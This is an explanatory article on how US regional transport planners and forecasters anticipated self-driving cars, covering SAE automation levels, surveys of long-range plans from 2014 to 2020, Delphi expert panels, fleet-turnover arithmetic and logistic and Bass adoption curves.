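# What transport planners' forecasts of self-driving cars show about anticipating AI deployment

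## What were transport planners asked to predict about self-driving cars?

A self-driving car is a car that a computer drives for at least part of a trip. Engineers had built experimental ones for decades, but around 2015 carmakers and technology firms began to promise that the public could use them within a few years. This mattered to the public bodies that plan roads and railways, because their plans cover the next 20 years or more. If the firms were right, the cars would arrive early in that period and might change how much people travelled and how many vehicles a road could carry. Planners had to estimate when this would happen or conclude that nobody could know.

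### Who plans transport, and why so far ahead

In the United States, several layers of government share transport planning. The federal government supplies money and sets the rules for plans, state transport departments write statewide plans, and cities manage things like parking and kerbs. Regional planning agencies, formally called metropolitan planning organizations (MPOs), work between the state and city levels, and each covers a community of 50,000 people or more. They do not design, build or run anything (Transportation Research Board, 2019). They have power because a project in the region can receive federal money only if it appears in the agency's long-range plan. A rail extension left out of the plan gets none until the agency amends it.

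Federal rules require a metropolitan plan to cover at least 20 years (*Planning Assistance and Standards*, eCFR, 2016). The agency must update the plan every five years, or every four where the air fails federal standards, and each update must again look at least 20 years ahead. The plan must project demand for moving people and goods, and the agency must show that it can reasonably expect to have the money to pay for the plan.

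Transport planners look decades ahead because a road or rail line takes years to build and then lasts for decades. *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles and the Boston MPO* (Central Transportation Planning Staff, 2017) said that fully autonomous cars might be decades away, but argued that Boston's regional planning agency had to start studying them at once because its plan committed it to projects over the next 25 years.

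An agency deciding whether to widen a motorway needs to forecast traffic in, say, 2040. If self-driving cars can travel closer together, the existing lanes may be enough. But if people who can read or sleep on the way choose to live farther out, even the widened road may fill. In March 2017, the San Francisco Bay Area's Metropolitan Transportation Commission put such questions to a group of experts. Their answers, published in the commission's *Autonomous Vehicles Perspective Paper* (2018), ranged from no gain in road capacity to a gain of 45 per cent, and from 5 to 40 per cent more vehicle miles travelled (VMT), the total distance that all vehicles drive. A planner could use estimates within these ranges to argue for or against the widening.

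The rules require an agency to use the latest estimates of population, land use, travel, employment, congestion and economic activity. They don't list vehicle technology, and they never required agencies to predict when self-driving cars would arrive. But any projection of traffic in 2040 depends on an assumption about who or what will be driving, even if nobody writes it down. In the spring of 2014, only one of the 25 largest agencies mentioned driverless vehicles in its plan, Government Technology reported.

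### The promises of 2015 to 2018

The most optimistic dates came from the companies. Early in 2015 Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's self-driving car project, said in his TED talk *How a driverless car sees the road* that his elder son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years. "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen," he said, which implied a date in the second half of 2019. Waymo's blog post *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015), written when the company was still a Google project, described the aim as a fully self-driving vehicle that could take anyone anywhere at the push of a button. The trade journal METRO Magazine reported that Google, Uber and most carmakers expected to have automated vehicles available to the public between 2018 and 2020. People who advised planners expected a longer wait. Guerra (2015), in *When Autonomous Cars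 Take to the Road*, an article for city planners, thought fully autonomous vehicles likely on ordinary streets within 20 years, which was still within the period covered by every long-range plan. By May 2018 the Oregon Department of Transportation's *Use Cases for Automated Vehicles* (2018) stated that "automated vehicles are here", citing a driverless taxi pilot that Waymo had begun in Phoenix and General Motors' plan for cars without steering wheels or pedals.

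### Levels and operating areas

A predicted date for "self-driving cars" means little unless the kind of car is specified. The usual classification is a six-level scale that the engineering standards body SAE International first issued in 2014. The current version is *J3016* (2021). The levels describe how driving is divided between person and machine, where "driving" means the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to what is on it.

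- **Level 0:** the person does all of it.
- **Level 1:** the system either steers or controls speed, and the person does the rest.
- **Level 2:** the system does both, but the person must still watch the road and supervise.
- **Level 3:** the system does the whole job while it is on, but a person must be ready to take over when it signals.
- **Level 4:** the system needs nobody in reserve. If a part fails, it brings the car to a safe stop by itself, for instance by pulling on to the shoulder with the hazard lights flashing. It can do all this only under set conditions.
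- **Level 5:** the same, without the set conditions.

The set conditions of a Level 4 car make up its operating area, which SAE calls the operational design domain: the places, roads, speeds and weather in which its makers designed it to drive itself. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, by day, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. So the level alone says little about what a car can do, and SAE's drafters insist that an accurate description needs the operating area as well. At Level 5 there is no such area to describe. The car must cope with any road in its part of the world, in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage. (A white-out snowstorm does not count against it.)

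A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries paying passengers with no driver aboard. Remote staff may send it guidance when it is stuck, such as a new path around roadworks. SAE calls this remote assistance, and the car is still Level 4 because the system does the driving. A remote worker who steers or brakes the car is a driver.

Level 4 in one city and Level 5 everywhere are separate predictions, because a company can prepare for one city by mapping the streets, choosing the hours and avoiding roads where its cars do badly, but none of that helps on a road nobody has mapped. Philadelphia's regional planning agency, DVRPC, forecast the two separately in *Preparing Greater Philadelphia for Highly Automated Vehicle Deployment* (2020). It wrote that Level 4 vehicles could be on the region's roads within a year and very probably would be within five to ten years, while Level 5 might be decades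 away.

Other writers were less careful or drew the line elsewhere. The Boston and Philadelphia staffs both used "highly automated vehicles" for Level 3 and above, so a forecast using that term could come true with a car that still needs a licensed driver. Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research organisation, has been revising one set of forecasts since 2013. Litman (2026) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* that most of the benefits need Level 5, because only then can cars carry people who cannot drive, or travel empty to fetch them. That is too strong under SAE's definitions, because a Level 4 robotaxi already does both within its operating area. Level 5 would add trips that start or end outside that area.

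### Forecasts, scenarios and targets

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, with a date or a probability attached. Litman, for example, expects about half of new vehicles to be autonomous by 2045. A scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future, which planners use to test a plan and do not present as the expected outcome. In "Delayed Expectations", one of four scenarios that the Philadelphia planners wrote, a long downturn leads most firms to give up on self-driving technology. A target is a date or share that a government commits to achieving. A city council would be setting a target if it resolved to run a quarter of its buses without drivers by 2035.

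These are easily confused in practice. Urmson's remark that one teenager would not need a licence was an aim, the company equivalent of a target. He had just asked himself on stage how soon the technology would come, and answered that it was "hard to say because it's a really complicated problem". The news site MyJoyOnline reported the remark as a drive to make the technology standard on the roads within five years, which is a much larger claim. A planner who followed the subject through the press would have read the larger claim without Urmson's doubt.

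"Scenario" also had an older meaning in American planning. Federal rules allow, but do not require, an agency to prepare several scenarios. The ones they encourage differ mostly in things a region decides or budgets for, such as investment strategy or where homes and jobs will go. The Philadelphia scenarios instead differ in events outside the region's control, such as a stagnant economy or a federal government that takes over development when private firms falter.

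### Shares of sales, of the fleet and of travel

Forecasts of how far self-driving cars will spread use different percentages. Sales share is self-driving cars' percentage of the new cars sold in a year, fleet share is their percentage of all cars in use, and travel share is their percentage of all distance driven. Litman's July 2017 projections, which the Boston staff reprinted, include all three.

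| Decade | Sales share | Fleet share | Travel share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020s | 2–5% | 1–2% | 1–4% |
| 2030s | 20–40% | 10–20% | 10–30% |
| 2040s | 40–60% | 20–40% | 30–50% |
| 2050s | 80–100% | 40–60% | 50–80% |

Self-driving cars' share of the fleet trails their share of sales because cars last for years. The average American passenger car was just over 11 years old when Guerra wrote in 2015, and hybrids were still a tiny part of the fleet some 15 years after the Toyota Prius went on sale. If drivers replaced 6 of every 100 cars each year and half of the new ones were self-driving, only 30 per cent of the fleet would be self-driving after ten years. Litman's 2026 edition projects that self-driving cars will reach half of sales in 2045 and half of the fleet 15 years later, in 2060.

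Self-driving cars' share of travel can exceed their share of the fleet, because the first ones are likely to be heavily used. If 2 cars in 100 are robotaxis and each covers five times the distance of an ordinary car, they account for about 9 per cent of all driving. Robotaxis will drive some of those miles with no passenger aboard, so a rising travel share need not mean that they are carrying more people. Travel share matters most for congestion and road wear, while fleet share is more relevant to parking. The two are easy to confuse. The Boston staff wrote that self-driving cars would do most of the driving in the 2040s, directly above a table that puts their share at 30 to 50 per cent.

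### What can be scored in 2026

Predictions with near-term dates can now be checked, but the result depends on what counts as a self-driving car. If it means a car that anyone can buy and that drives itself anywhere, the promises for 2018 to 2020 failed. If driverless cars in one area count, some of the promises came close to being right, since the Philadelphia planners recorded that Waymo began running cars without a safety driver in Chandler, Arizona, in 2020. It is fair to judge forecasters by the level of automation and the place they named, and to count vagueness as a fault in the forecast where they named neither.

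Forecasts with wide ranges or hedged wording need similar care. The Bay Area's experts expected Level 5 cars to be available 3 to 13 years after March 2017. None were available by the early end of that range, but the late end is in 2030, so the forecast looks worse than it did but isn't yet wrong. The Philadelphia planners wrote that Level 4 cars "could" arrive within a year, which commits them to almost nothing. They also called arrival within five to ten years "very likely", a claim that could prove wrong, but that period runs until the end of 2030.

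Forecasts of which uses would come first can also be checked, and the check is more informative because the agencies disagreed. The Bay Area staff expected ride services run by company fleets to be among the early uses and privately owned cars to lag. The Philadelphia staff saw the strongest business cases for Level 4 in freight between depots, small delivery robots and automated shuttles. Readers can also compare the obstacles that planners listed, such as software limits, regulation and weak business models, with those that actually delayed companies.

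There are still too few robotaxis to test forecasts that self-driving cars would raise a region's vehicle miles traveled (VMT) by 5 to 40 per cent. But researchers can already measure how many miles robotaxis drive empty and how they affect traffic on the streets where they are common.

Nobody can yet check a share assumed for 2050, but an earlier point on the same curve can be checked sooner. Litman's 2017 figure of 2 to 5 per cent of sales in the 2020s can be checked at the end of 2029. The Boston staff took their numbers from Litman and set them beside the companies' earlier dates. If the numbers prove wrong, the error is Litman's, and the agency is responsible for its choice of source.

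Scenarios need a different test. The Philadelphia planners wrote four, knowing that at most one could happen, so three misses are not evidence that they did poor work. It is fairer to ask whether any of the four came close to what happened in the region, and whether writing them changed any of the agency's decisions.

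## How many plans took self-driving cars into account?

In 2014 almost none of the large US regional agencies had written about self-driving cars in their long-range plans. By 2019 most had, though usually in a few paragraphs that committed them to nothing. Several groups of researchers tracked this change by reading and classifying the plans.

### The first counts

Erick Guerra, a city planning professor at the University of Pennsylvania, read the plans that the 25 largest regional agencies had in place in the spring of 2014. He found only one mention of self-driving cars, a sidebar in the Philadelphia agency's plan about how uncertain the technology was, according to Government Technology's *Ironically, Government Planners Don’t Have Plans for Autonomous Vehicles*.

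Guerra then interviewed 15 planners from regional agencies, who spoke anonymously. Guerra (2015), in *New Research*, reported that the planners did not know when self-driving cars would come or how they would affect travel, and could not connect the possible effects to the way their agencies choose investments. These problems mattered more than unfamiliarity with the technology or disbelief in it, neither of which explained much. One interviewee called it "pondering the imponderable". Agencies compare projects using forecasts of traffic and cost, and planners who don't know how self-driving cars will change travel have no number to put in those forecasts.

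All but a couple of the interviewees had done some work on self-driving cars outside the plan, such as holding focus groups or meeting experts. The agencies in Atlanta, San Francisco and Seattle had built models of how the cars might affect travel. The planners had some reason to sound well informed because they were talking to a professor who studied self-driving cars, so the models are stronger evidence of the agencies' interest than the planners' own accounts.

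City governments had written just as little. In 2015 the National League of Cities, an association of those governments, examined transport plans from the 50 largest cities and the largest city in each state. Only 6 per cent of the plans considered driverless technology. *Cities Are Putting Off Plans for Self-Driving Cars* (Brasuell, 2015) reported that only 3 per cent considered Uber and Lyft, although those companies already operated in 60 of the 68 places. Planners were slow to write down anything new, even services people used every day, so their omission of driverless cars, which were not yet in service, is weak evidence of what they believed about them.

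In 2016 Florida passed a law requiring the state's regional agencies to consider, in their long-range plans, what infrastructure changes self-driving cars would need. Srinivasan, Lugo and colleagues (2016), in *Surveying Florida MPO Readiness to Incorporate Innovative Technologies*, read the existing plans, which were older than the law, and found relevant language in about a third. They counted even Indian River County's plan, which said only that the agency would monitor the technology, and Charlotte County's, which described driver-assistance devices such as collision warnings.

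Two Florida agencies had passed on other people's forecasts. Pinellas County's staff wrote that, according to market experts, fully autonomous cars could be on sale around 2020. Lee County's staff repeated a marketing firm's prediction that 92 per cent of American cars would have self-driving features by 2030. A rough check would have shown that this figure was out of reach, unless "features" meant aids that many cars already had. If drivers replace 6 per cent of cars each year, fitting the features to every new car from 2016 onwards would reach only 84 per cent by 2030.

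Srinivasan and colleagues also surveyed the 27 agencies, and 23 replied, sending 21 responses because three agencies shared a staff contact. In at least 19 of the 21 responses, agencies said they needed a process for handling the uncertainty, a plausible set of scenarios, some idea of when self-driving cars would go on sale and how quickly people would buy them, and information on how travel would change. The legislature had told agencies to consider self-driving cars, but about three-quarters of the responses also included a request for definitions of the terms.

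### Fifty-two agencies, 2018 to 2020

Miller, Pendyala and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging Approaches to Autonomous Vehicles in Transportation Policy and Planning*, made a wider count. They searched the plans of the regional agencies for every metropolitan area of more than a million people, 52 in all, for words such as "autonomous" and "self-driving", and read the plans that contained them. They collected the plans in late summer 2018 and again a year later to see what agencies changed when they renewed a plan.

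In 2018, 21 of the plans left the cars out, 24 discussed them without adopting any policy, and 7 contained policies. A year later the figures were 11, 29 and 12. Twelve agencies had issued new plans or drafts in between, and only New Orleans still left the subject out. The 2018 plans, sorted by year, suggest that much of the silence was simply a matter of age:

| Year of plan | Plans | No mention | Mention only | Policy |
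|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2015 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 2016 | 13 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 2017 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2018 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

An agency that renewed its plan in 2015 could look negligent in 2018 just because its next plan was not yet due. Plans also did not always reflect what their agencies were doing. The plans for Miami, Boston and San Francisco all counted as not mentioning self-driving cars in 2018, but the three agencies had published separate documents on the subject.

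The table also gives little evidence that Florida's law had much effect. The Miami and Tampa agencies both added self-driving cars to their 2019 drafts, as the law required, but so did nearly every agency elsewhere that renewed its plan that year.

*When the Autonomous Vehicles Come, Will Cities Be Ready for Them?* (Fink, 2019) describes a study in which MIT researchers read the general plans of the 25 largest US cities and surveyed officials in 120. Only 36 per cent of the large cities' plans mentioned self-driving cars, and 24 per cent of those cities had published separate strategies. Very few of the officials said their city had a clear plan. According to METRO Magazine, the National League of Cities reported that more than half of the largest cities were preparing for the cars, up from under 10 per cent three years earlier. Most of the difference probably comes from the word "preparing",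 since a city can run a trial without putting anything in its plan.

The most recent count was published in 2024, but its evidence is from 2020. In *Planning for uncertain transportation futures*, McAslan, Kenney and colleagues (2024), from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and several other universities, returned to the 52 largest agencies. They looked for "emerging technologies" in general, which could mean anything from electric cars to flying taxis. Four plans didn't mention these technologies, 9 mentioned them briefly, 15 had a section on them, 8 had a chapter, and 16 discussed them throughout.

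Some of the apparent big advance since 2019 comes from the broader subject these figures cover. The coding was also imprecise. The earlier team listed Rochester's 2016 plan among those discussing self-driving cars, but McAslan and colleagues recorded no mention of emerging technology in it. Differences of two or three agencies between the studies therefore mean little.

McAslan and colleagues then read the documents of 35 agencies closely. Of these, 24 had policies or at least discussed them, and 12 described new planning methods, mainly scenarios that included emerging technologies. Most of the policies were about preparing the agency itself by training staff, managing data, setting up committees and running trials. Newer plans were hardly more thorough than older ones, which suggests that agencies did not keep developing the subject once they had added it.

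Nobody seems to have repeated the count for plans written since then. *Boon or Bane?* (2026) covers documents from 52 regional agencies, but its subject is electric cars. The American Planning Association's *Autonomous Vehicles* page repeats a claim that 93 per cent of US cities are preparing to integrate self-driving cars by 2030. That figure probably comes from Verra Mobility (2024), a traffic technology company that commissioned a survey of 100 city technology officials. The company reported that 93 per cent of cities expected to have to be ready within five years, not that they had plans. Individual plans show continued interest. The Missouri transport department's draft *2026 Long-Range Transportation Plan* (2026) has a chapter on emerging technologies that names five interstate highways as the main corridors for deployment.

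### Silence, mention, scenario, policy

Agencies left self-driving cars out of their plans, mentioned them, included them in scenarios, or adopted a policy on them. Some combined these responses.

Plans that mentioned self-driving cars usually listed possible effects and promised to keep watching. Denver's staff said they would monitor the technology and any legislation. Tucson's staff went further, saying they expected new transport trends to have considerable effects on the region, but they wrote that exploring these was "outside the scope of the current planning effort". Their uncertainty still prompted them to develop a scenario-based planning model. Chicago's agency also based its decisions on scenarios, looking for plans that would meet the region's goals whichever technologies arrived, and the Bay Area's agency adopted the method for its 2050 plan.

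Policies varied more. The Dallas–Fort Worth agency said it would maintain existing roads well enough for automated vehicles before building new ones, and explore such vehicles as an alternative to adding lanes. Las Vegas planned better pavement and clearer lane markings. Ten of the 12 agencies with policies in 2019 had one on infrastructure, and several wanted new communications networks to let cars exchange messages with roadside equipment.

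A plan with a policy on self-driving cars was not always better than one that only mentioned them. Good pavement and clear markings help human drivers too, so an agency that invests in them loses little if self-driving cars arrive late. A communications network built for self-driving cars is a riskier investment because its value depends on how the cars will work. In Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge* (2026), the planning professor Wei Li pointed out that the cars rely on their own cameras, radar and other sensors, so small towns do not need embedded road sensors or dedicated lanes to accommodate them. An agency that had waited to build these would have avoided the expense.

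### When silence was reasonable, and what it cost

An agency could defend leaving self-driving cars out of its plan if they affected none of its decisions, for example if it would repair the same bridges and buy the same buses whether the cars arrived in 2020 or 2050. It could also reconsider them when it next updated the plan, within four or five years. This defence has held up fairly well for the plans of 2014 and 2015. Nearly all the large agencies had replaced those plans by late 2020, and Waymo opened its fully driverless service to the general public only in October of that year, in part of the Phoenix area.

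The defence is weaker for an agency that was deciding whether to widen a motorway or extend a railway into the suburbs, because leaving out self-driving cars favoured building. Most of the model runs from Atlanta, San Francisco and Seattle predicted 5 to 20 per cent more vehicle miles travelled and less walking, cycling and use of public transport. The only run that predicted less driving included a charge of $1.65 a mile. In *Planning for Cars that Drive Themselves*, Guerra concluded that new suburban rail and wider highways tend to perform worse once planners consider the range of possible effects.

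Miller and colleagues also argued against waiting because governments find a technology harder to manage once it is widespread, a point that goes back to Collingridge in 1980. They said governments should learn to manage it while it is still rare. But that is also when governments know least about it, and a rule written in 2015 would have rested on guesses about who would run the cars and where.

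Some of the trouble that Miller and colleagues feared has arrived. According to *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from the National Association of City Transportation Officials for its member city transport departments, city officials have few tools, if any, for steering robotaxi companies towards city goals, and staff rarely get data on congestion and safety. Companies sometimes launch with little notice. Cities mostly have no new money for the work, so they take staff off other projects.

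Better long-range plans would not have prevented most of this, because regional agencies do not license taxis, and in many places state law stops cities from regulating robotaxis at all. NACTO names Florida and Texas as examples, though Florida also requires its regional agencies to plan for self-driving cars.

Austin, which is under the Texas ban, still collects some data on self-driving cars. Its transport staff set up a working group with the emergency services, the public schools and the airport. They log each incident involving a self-driving car, send the details to the company and follow up until the fix works. They have recorded 296 incidents since 2023, according to Planning Magazine. They developed much of this system when the cars arrived, by consulting officials in Phoenix and San Francisco. Tempe, Arizona, influences where robotaxis stop by managing its downtown kerb, which does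 not depend on a forecast either. On this evidence, a city was probably worse off having nobody assigned to self-driving cars when they arrived than having no chapter on them in its regional plan.

### Doubtful about dates, hopeful about effects

Morris (2015) contrasted the League of Cities' 6 per cent with the early dates that Nissan, Volvo, Toyota and Google gave for self-driving cars. Few agencies wrote those dates into their plans. Leaving self-driving cars out of a plan doesn't prove caution, since many cities had also ignored Uber, but planners who did discuss timing often expected a longer wait than the companies did. The Central Transportation Planning Staff in Boston thought full autonomy might be decades away, even though federal highway officials had asked every regional agency to prepare. In 2020, agency staff in Seattle and Chicago told McAslan and colleagues that self-driving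 cars were many years off and so not an immediate concern, although both agencies discussed emerging technology throughout their plans.

There were exceptions. Pinellas and Lee Counties repeated ambitious forecasts, and the Bay Area's Metropolitan Transportation Commission published a range of dates for Level 5 that began only three years away.

Agencies were much less sceptical about what the cars would do once they arrived. Miller and colleagues found 23 plans that cited safety benefits and only 3 that discussed safety risks. Birmingham's staff wrote in 2019 that dramatic safety improvements were predicted "with a high degree of certainty". Miller and colleagues objected that serious questions remained about pedestrians, cyclists and streets that self-driving cars would share with human drivers. In Florida, practically every agency that answered the 2016 survey expected the technology to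 help with mobility and highway safety. Many were unsure about its effect on other goals, such as economic growth and pedestrian safety, but very few expected harm.

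## How did planners estimate when self-driving cars would spread?

Agencies that put a date in a plan usually took it from somebody else, as the Boston staff did when they reprinted Litman's projections. The forecasters they relied on had no sales of self-driving cars to extrapolate from, so they compared the cars with older technologies, polled experts, borrowed adoption curves from other products, or asked drivers what they would buy. Each method replaced the missing sales data with an assumption, and the forecast was very sensitive to that assumption.

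### Analogy with earlier car technologies

Litman assumes that Level 5 cars will go on sale in the late 2020s, expensive at first and limited in what they can do. He then looks at how long earlier car technologies took to spread after they went on sale.

| Technology | Time to spread | Extra cost | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 50 years (1940s–1990s) | $1,500 | 90% in the US, 50% worldwide |
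| Air bags | 25 years (1973–1998) | a few hundred dollars | 100%, by federal mandate |
| Navigation systems | over 30 years (from 1985) | $500 and falling | probably over 80% |
| Hybrid engines | over 25 years (from the 1990s) | $5,000 | about 4% so far |

Carmakers usually offer a new technology first as an option on more expensive models, and few people replace a car just to get it. Litman concludes that such technologies normally need three to five decades to reach 90 per cent of the fleet. He expects self-driving cars to take longer than the examples in the table because the technology is more complex and costs more. He therefore estimates that they will make up half of new sales by about 2045 and half the fleet by about 2060.

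The 2026 edition is inconsistent about the first of those dates. Litman's summary gives 2045, but his table puts self-driving cars at only 20 to 40 per cent of sales in the 2040s and 40 to 60 per cent in the 2050s. He moved the figures in the 2017 table a decade later but probably didn't update the summary.

The method also depends on which technology the forecaster picks and which date they count from. Carmakers introduced air bags in 1973, made them standard on some models from 1988 and were required by law to fit them to every car by 1998. That is 25 years from the first sale but only ten from the first standard fitting. Hybrids went on sale in 1997 and still made up only 2 to 3 per cent of sales between 2010 and 2020. Forecasts based on air bags and on hybrids would differ by decades, and there's no obvious way to tell which technology self-driving cars resemble more. Even with a perfect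 match, a planner would learn only how long the spread takes after Level 5 cars go on sale, so Litman has to assume the starting date.

Litman also lists electric cars as a slow case, but his evidence is out of date. The April 2026 edition still puts them at about 1 per cent of vehicle sales, which is roughly right for battery cars in 2018. *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) and Alternative Fuel Vehicle (AFV) Florida Market Penetration Rate* (Concas, Kolpakov and colleagues, 2019), a study for Florida's transport department, put battery cars and plug-in hybrids together at 2 per cent of US sales that year. About half of those were battery cars. By 2024 battery cars were about 8 per cent of US sales. A federal tax credit of up to $7,500 helped buyers, and buyers of self-driving cars may get nothing similar. Still, an eightfold rise in six years is poor evidence that car technologies always spread slowly.

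### How long it takes to replace the cars

People keep their old cars for years, however fast sales of self-driving cars grow. The figures that Concas and colleagues give for electric cars imply that about 270 million light vehicles are in use in the United States and about 18 million are sold each year. If every new car from January 2035 drove itself and replaced a human-driven car, replacing them all would take 270 ÷ 18 = 15 years, until the end of 2049.

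That is the fastest case, because some new cars will replace young ones that crashed. At the other extreme, if every car had the same 1-in-15 chance of being scrapped each year, whatever its age, the self-driving share after *t* years would be 1 − (14/15)^*t*, which reaches half after about 10 years and 90 per cent after about 33. The actual pace lies between these two cases, since owners mostly scrap old cars.

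Self-driving cars' share of miles travelled would grow faster than their share of the fleet, because people drive new cars more. By Litman's figures, a car travels about 15,000 miles in its first year, 10,000 in its tenth and 5,000 in its fifteenth. Cars more than ten years old make up about half the fleet but cover a fifth of the miles. So if every car sold from 2035 drove itself, self-driving cars would do about four-fifths of the driving by 2045.

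On Litman's own mileage figures, most travel could be autonomous by 2045 if about five in eight cars built after 2035 were autonomous, with no early scrapping. He writes instead that almost all of them would have to be autonomous, and that owners would have to scrap many working cars early. The mileage data are from 2012 and cars last longer now, so the real threshold is probably somewhat higher than five in eight. The slowness in his forecast therefore comes partly from replacement time but mostly from the slow rise in autonomous cars' share of sales, from 2–5 per cent in the 2030s to 80–100 per cent in the 2060s. The evidence for that slow rise is the analogy.

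### Robotaxis, and the forecasts modelled on phones

A robotaxi company can gain a large share of travel without replacing many cars, because each robotaxi can cover far more miles than a private car. America's 270 million light vehicles cover about 2.7 trillion miles a year, or 10,000 miles each. If a robotaxi covered 60,000 miles a year, or about 165 a day, about 4.5 million of them could do a tenth of all the driving. Carmakers sell that many cars in three months. Doing the same with privately owned self-driving cars would take 27 million of them if each covered the usual 10,000 miles.

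Car navigation, one of Litman's own examples, spread in a similar way. Drivers had to buy a new car or an expensive accessory to get a factory-fitted system, but phone apps such as Google Maps gave them directions in the car they already had. Robotaxis also let passengers ride in a self-driving car without buying one.

One of the boldest forecasts of the 2010s came from the think tank RethinkX, which predicted in 2017 that by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval, fleets of autonomous electric taxis would provide 95 per cent of US passenger miles. Litman groups it with reports by ARK Investment Management and the consultancy McKinsey. He objects that most such forecasters have a financial interest in the industry and base their predictions on how digital cameras, smartphones and personal computers spread. He points out that a phone failure is seldom fatal, and that cars cost more,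 last longer and are more strictly regulated. These reports are also written for investors, he adds, so they focus on sales, while planners need to know what share of the fleet and of travel self-driving cars will account for.

These are reasons for caution, but fleet turnover alone does not rule out the RethinkX figure. At 60,000 miles a year each, about 43 million robotaxis could do 95 per cent of the driving, and that is fewer cars than are sold in two and a half years. The prediction also depended on regulators approving the cars, the cars working almost everywhere, and most households giving up their own. Litman gives stronger reasons to doubt that households would do so. People keep child seats and tools in their cars, waiting for a robotaxi in a suburb or the countryside might take 10 to 20 minutes, and sharing is generally cheaper only for people who drive less than about 6,000 miles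 a year.

According to McKinsey's *Where to next?*, US robotaxis now give more than 450,000 rides a week. If a ride averages five miles, that is about 4 of every 100,000 miles Americans drive. So robotaxi use today is limited by how many cars the companies run and where they can run them. A planner would have needed to forecast the companies' expansion, and could not have done so from the history of air bags.

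### Asking experts

In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions in two or more rounds and may revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. Kroesen et al. (2023) point out that such surveys are almost the only studies that track how opinions about future transport innovations change.

The consultancy Fehr & Peers ran a Delphi survey in early 2018 with 27 people from universities, public agencies and technology firms, including some of its own staff. *What do Leading Transportation Experts Say About AV Travel in 2050?* reports that the panel expected self-driving cars to make up more of the fleet in 2050 than other studies did, which averaged about 60 per cent. The panel also expected parking costs to halve and public transport trips to take about 30 per cent less time. Fehr & Peers called the Delphi a technique for producing "a highly-accurate group forecast", but its experts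 disagreed widely about parking, running costs and public transport. That disagreement supports the firm's advice to clients to plan with scenarios more than it supports the claim of accuracy.

Kohli and Willumsen (2016), in *Traffic Forecasting and Autonomous Vehicles*, published more detail about a two-round survey of 45 experienced traffic modellers, some of them recruited through a LinkedIn group. The question covered Levels 4 and 5 together, as cars that ordinary people could buy. The average answers were:

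| | Available to buy | 10% of the fleet | 20% of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 2023 | 2032 | 2037 |
| US and Canada | 2021 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Western Europe | 2025 | 2033 | 2039 |

The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically fall from the average, was about three years for the date of sale and seven years for the 10 per cent mark. Kohli and Willumsen reported "more dispersion than consensus" and warned readers not to treat the averages as a forecast. For their own traffic modelling, they assumed self-driving cars would be available by 2026 at the latest.

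The North American answers look less plausible when set against annual car sales, a check the modellers could have made themselves. If sales began in 2021, reaching a tenth of the fleet by 2028 would take about 27 million cars in seven years, or about a fifth of all cars sold over the period. Because sales would start from zero, the share would have to be well over a fifth by the end. Hybrids had only 2 to 3 per cent of sales more than a decade after their launch. Kohli and Willumsen suggested that companies like Uber could speed things up by replacing drivers en masse. But if 27 million robotaxis each covered 60,000 miles a year, they would do 60 per cent of all American driving.

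News may also have influenced the panel. During the second round, Uber announced that it would offer some customers rides in self-driving Volvos, and the North American average for the date of sale was a year earlier than in the first round. Several experts answered that saving travel time would be worth more to people in self-driving cars than to people driving themselves, even though passengers can work or sleep. Kohli and Willumsen doubted that everyone had understood the question in the same way.

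Experts on other panels, including the Bay Area's, disagreed as much. Hopkins and Schwanen asked when 15 per cent of new vehicles would be at Level 3 or above, and found considerable disagreement. They also had trouble recruiting experts and called their findings exploratory. LeSage's *Transportation Experts Think Electric, Automated, and Shared Rides Will Soon Reach Wide Adoption* describes a University of California, Davis survey in which about 70 per cent of 40 experts thought fully autonomous cars would exceed a fifth of US sales by 2040. Litman's table puts their share between a fifth and two-fifths in that decade, so he and most of the panel roughly agreed on this point. Delphi surveys showed planners how uncertain experts were, but agencies that used only the averages lost that information.

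### Adoption curves

New products often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills. Two formulas describe this S-shape. The simpler is the logistic curve:

*S*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

*S*(*t*) is the share in year *t*, *L* is the ceiling that the share approaches, *m* is the year it reaches half the ceiling, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. Growth from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 4.4 ÷ *k* years.

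With no sales data, a forecaster has to guess the ceiling and two points on the curve. Suppose the ceiling is 100 per cent of sales and the guesses are 2 per cent in 2030 and 50 per cent in 2045. Then *k* is 0.26, and the share reaches 90 per cent in 2053. Changing the 2030 guess to 5 per cent lowers *k* to 0.20 and moves that date to 2056. The formula calculates the share for every other year from the guesses, but it adds no evidence that they are right.

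Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published the other formula in 1969. It gives the number of buyers in each year:

*n*(*t*) = (*p* + *q* × *N*(*t*) / *M*) × (*M* − *N*(*t*))

*M* is the market potential, the number of people who will ever buy, and *N*(*t*) is the number who have bought so far. The second bracket is the number still to buy, and the first is the fraction of them who buy this year. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, represents buying on one's own initiative. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, represents buying because others have, so its effect grows with the number of owners. Annual sales peak after ln(*q*/*p*) ÷ (*p* + *q*) years.

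Forecasters can estimate all three parameters for a product that has been on sale for some years, but for a product nobody has sold they base them on other products. In *Market Penetration Model for Autonomous Vehicles on the Basis of Earlier Technology Adoption Experience* (2016), Lavasani, Jin and Du fitted the formula to the US history of other products and then chose values for self-driving cars. The last column below is calculated from *p* and *q*.

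| Product | *p* | *q* | Years to peak sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid cars | 0.0104 | 0.390 | 9 |
| Internet subscriptions | 0.0067 | 0.391 | 10 |
| Mobile phones | 0.0017 | 0.264 | 19 |
| Cars, from 1920 | 0.0002 | 0.091 | 65 |
| Self-driving cars (chosen) | 0.0010 | 0.342 | 17 |

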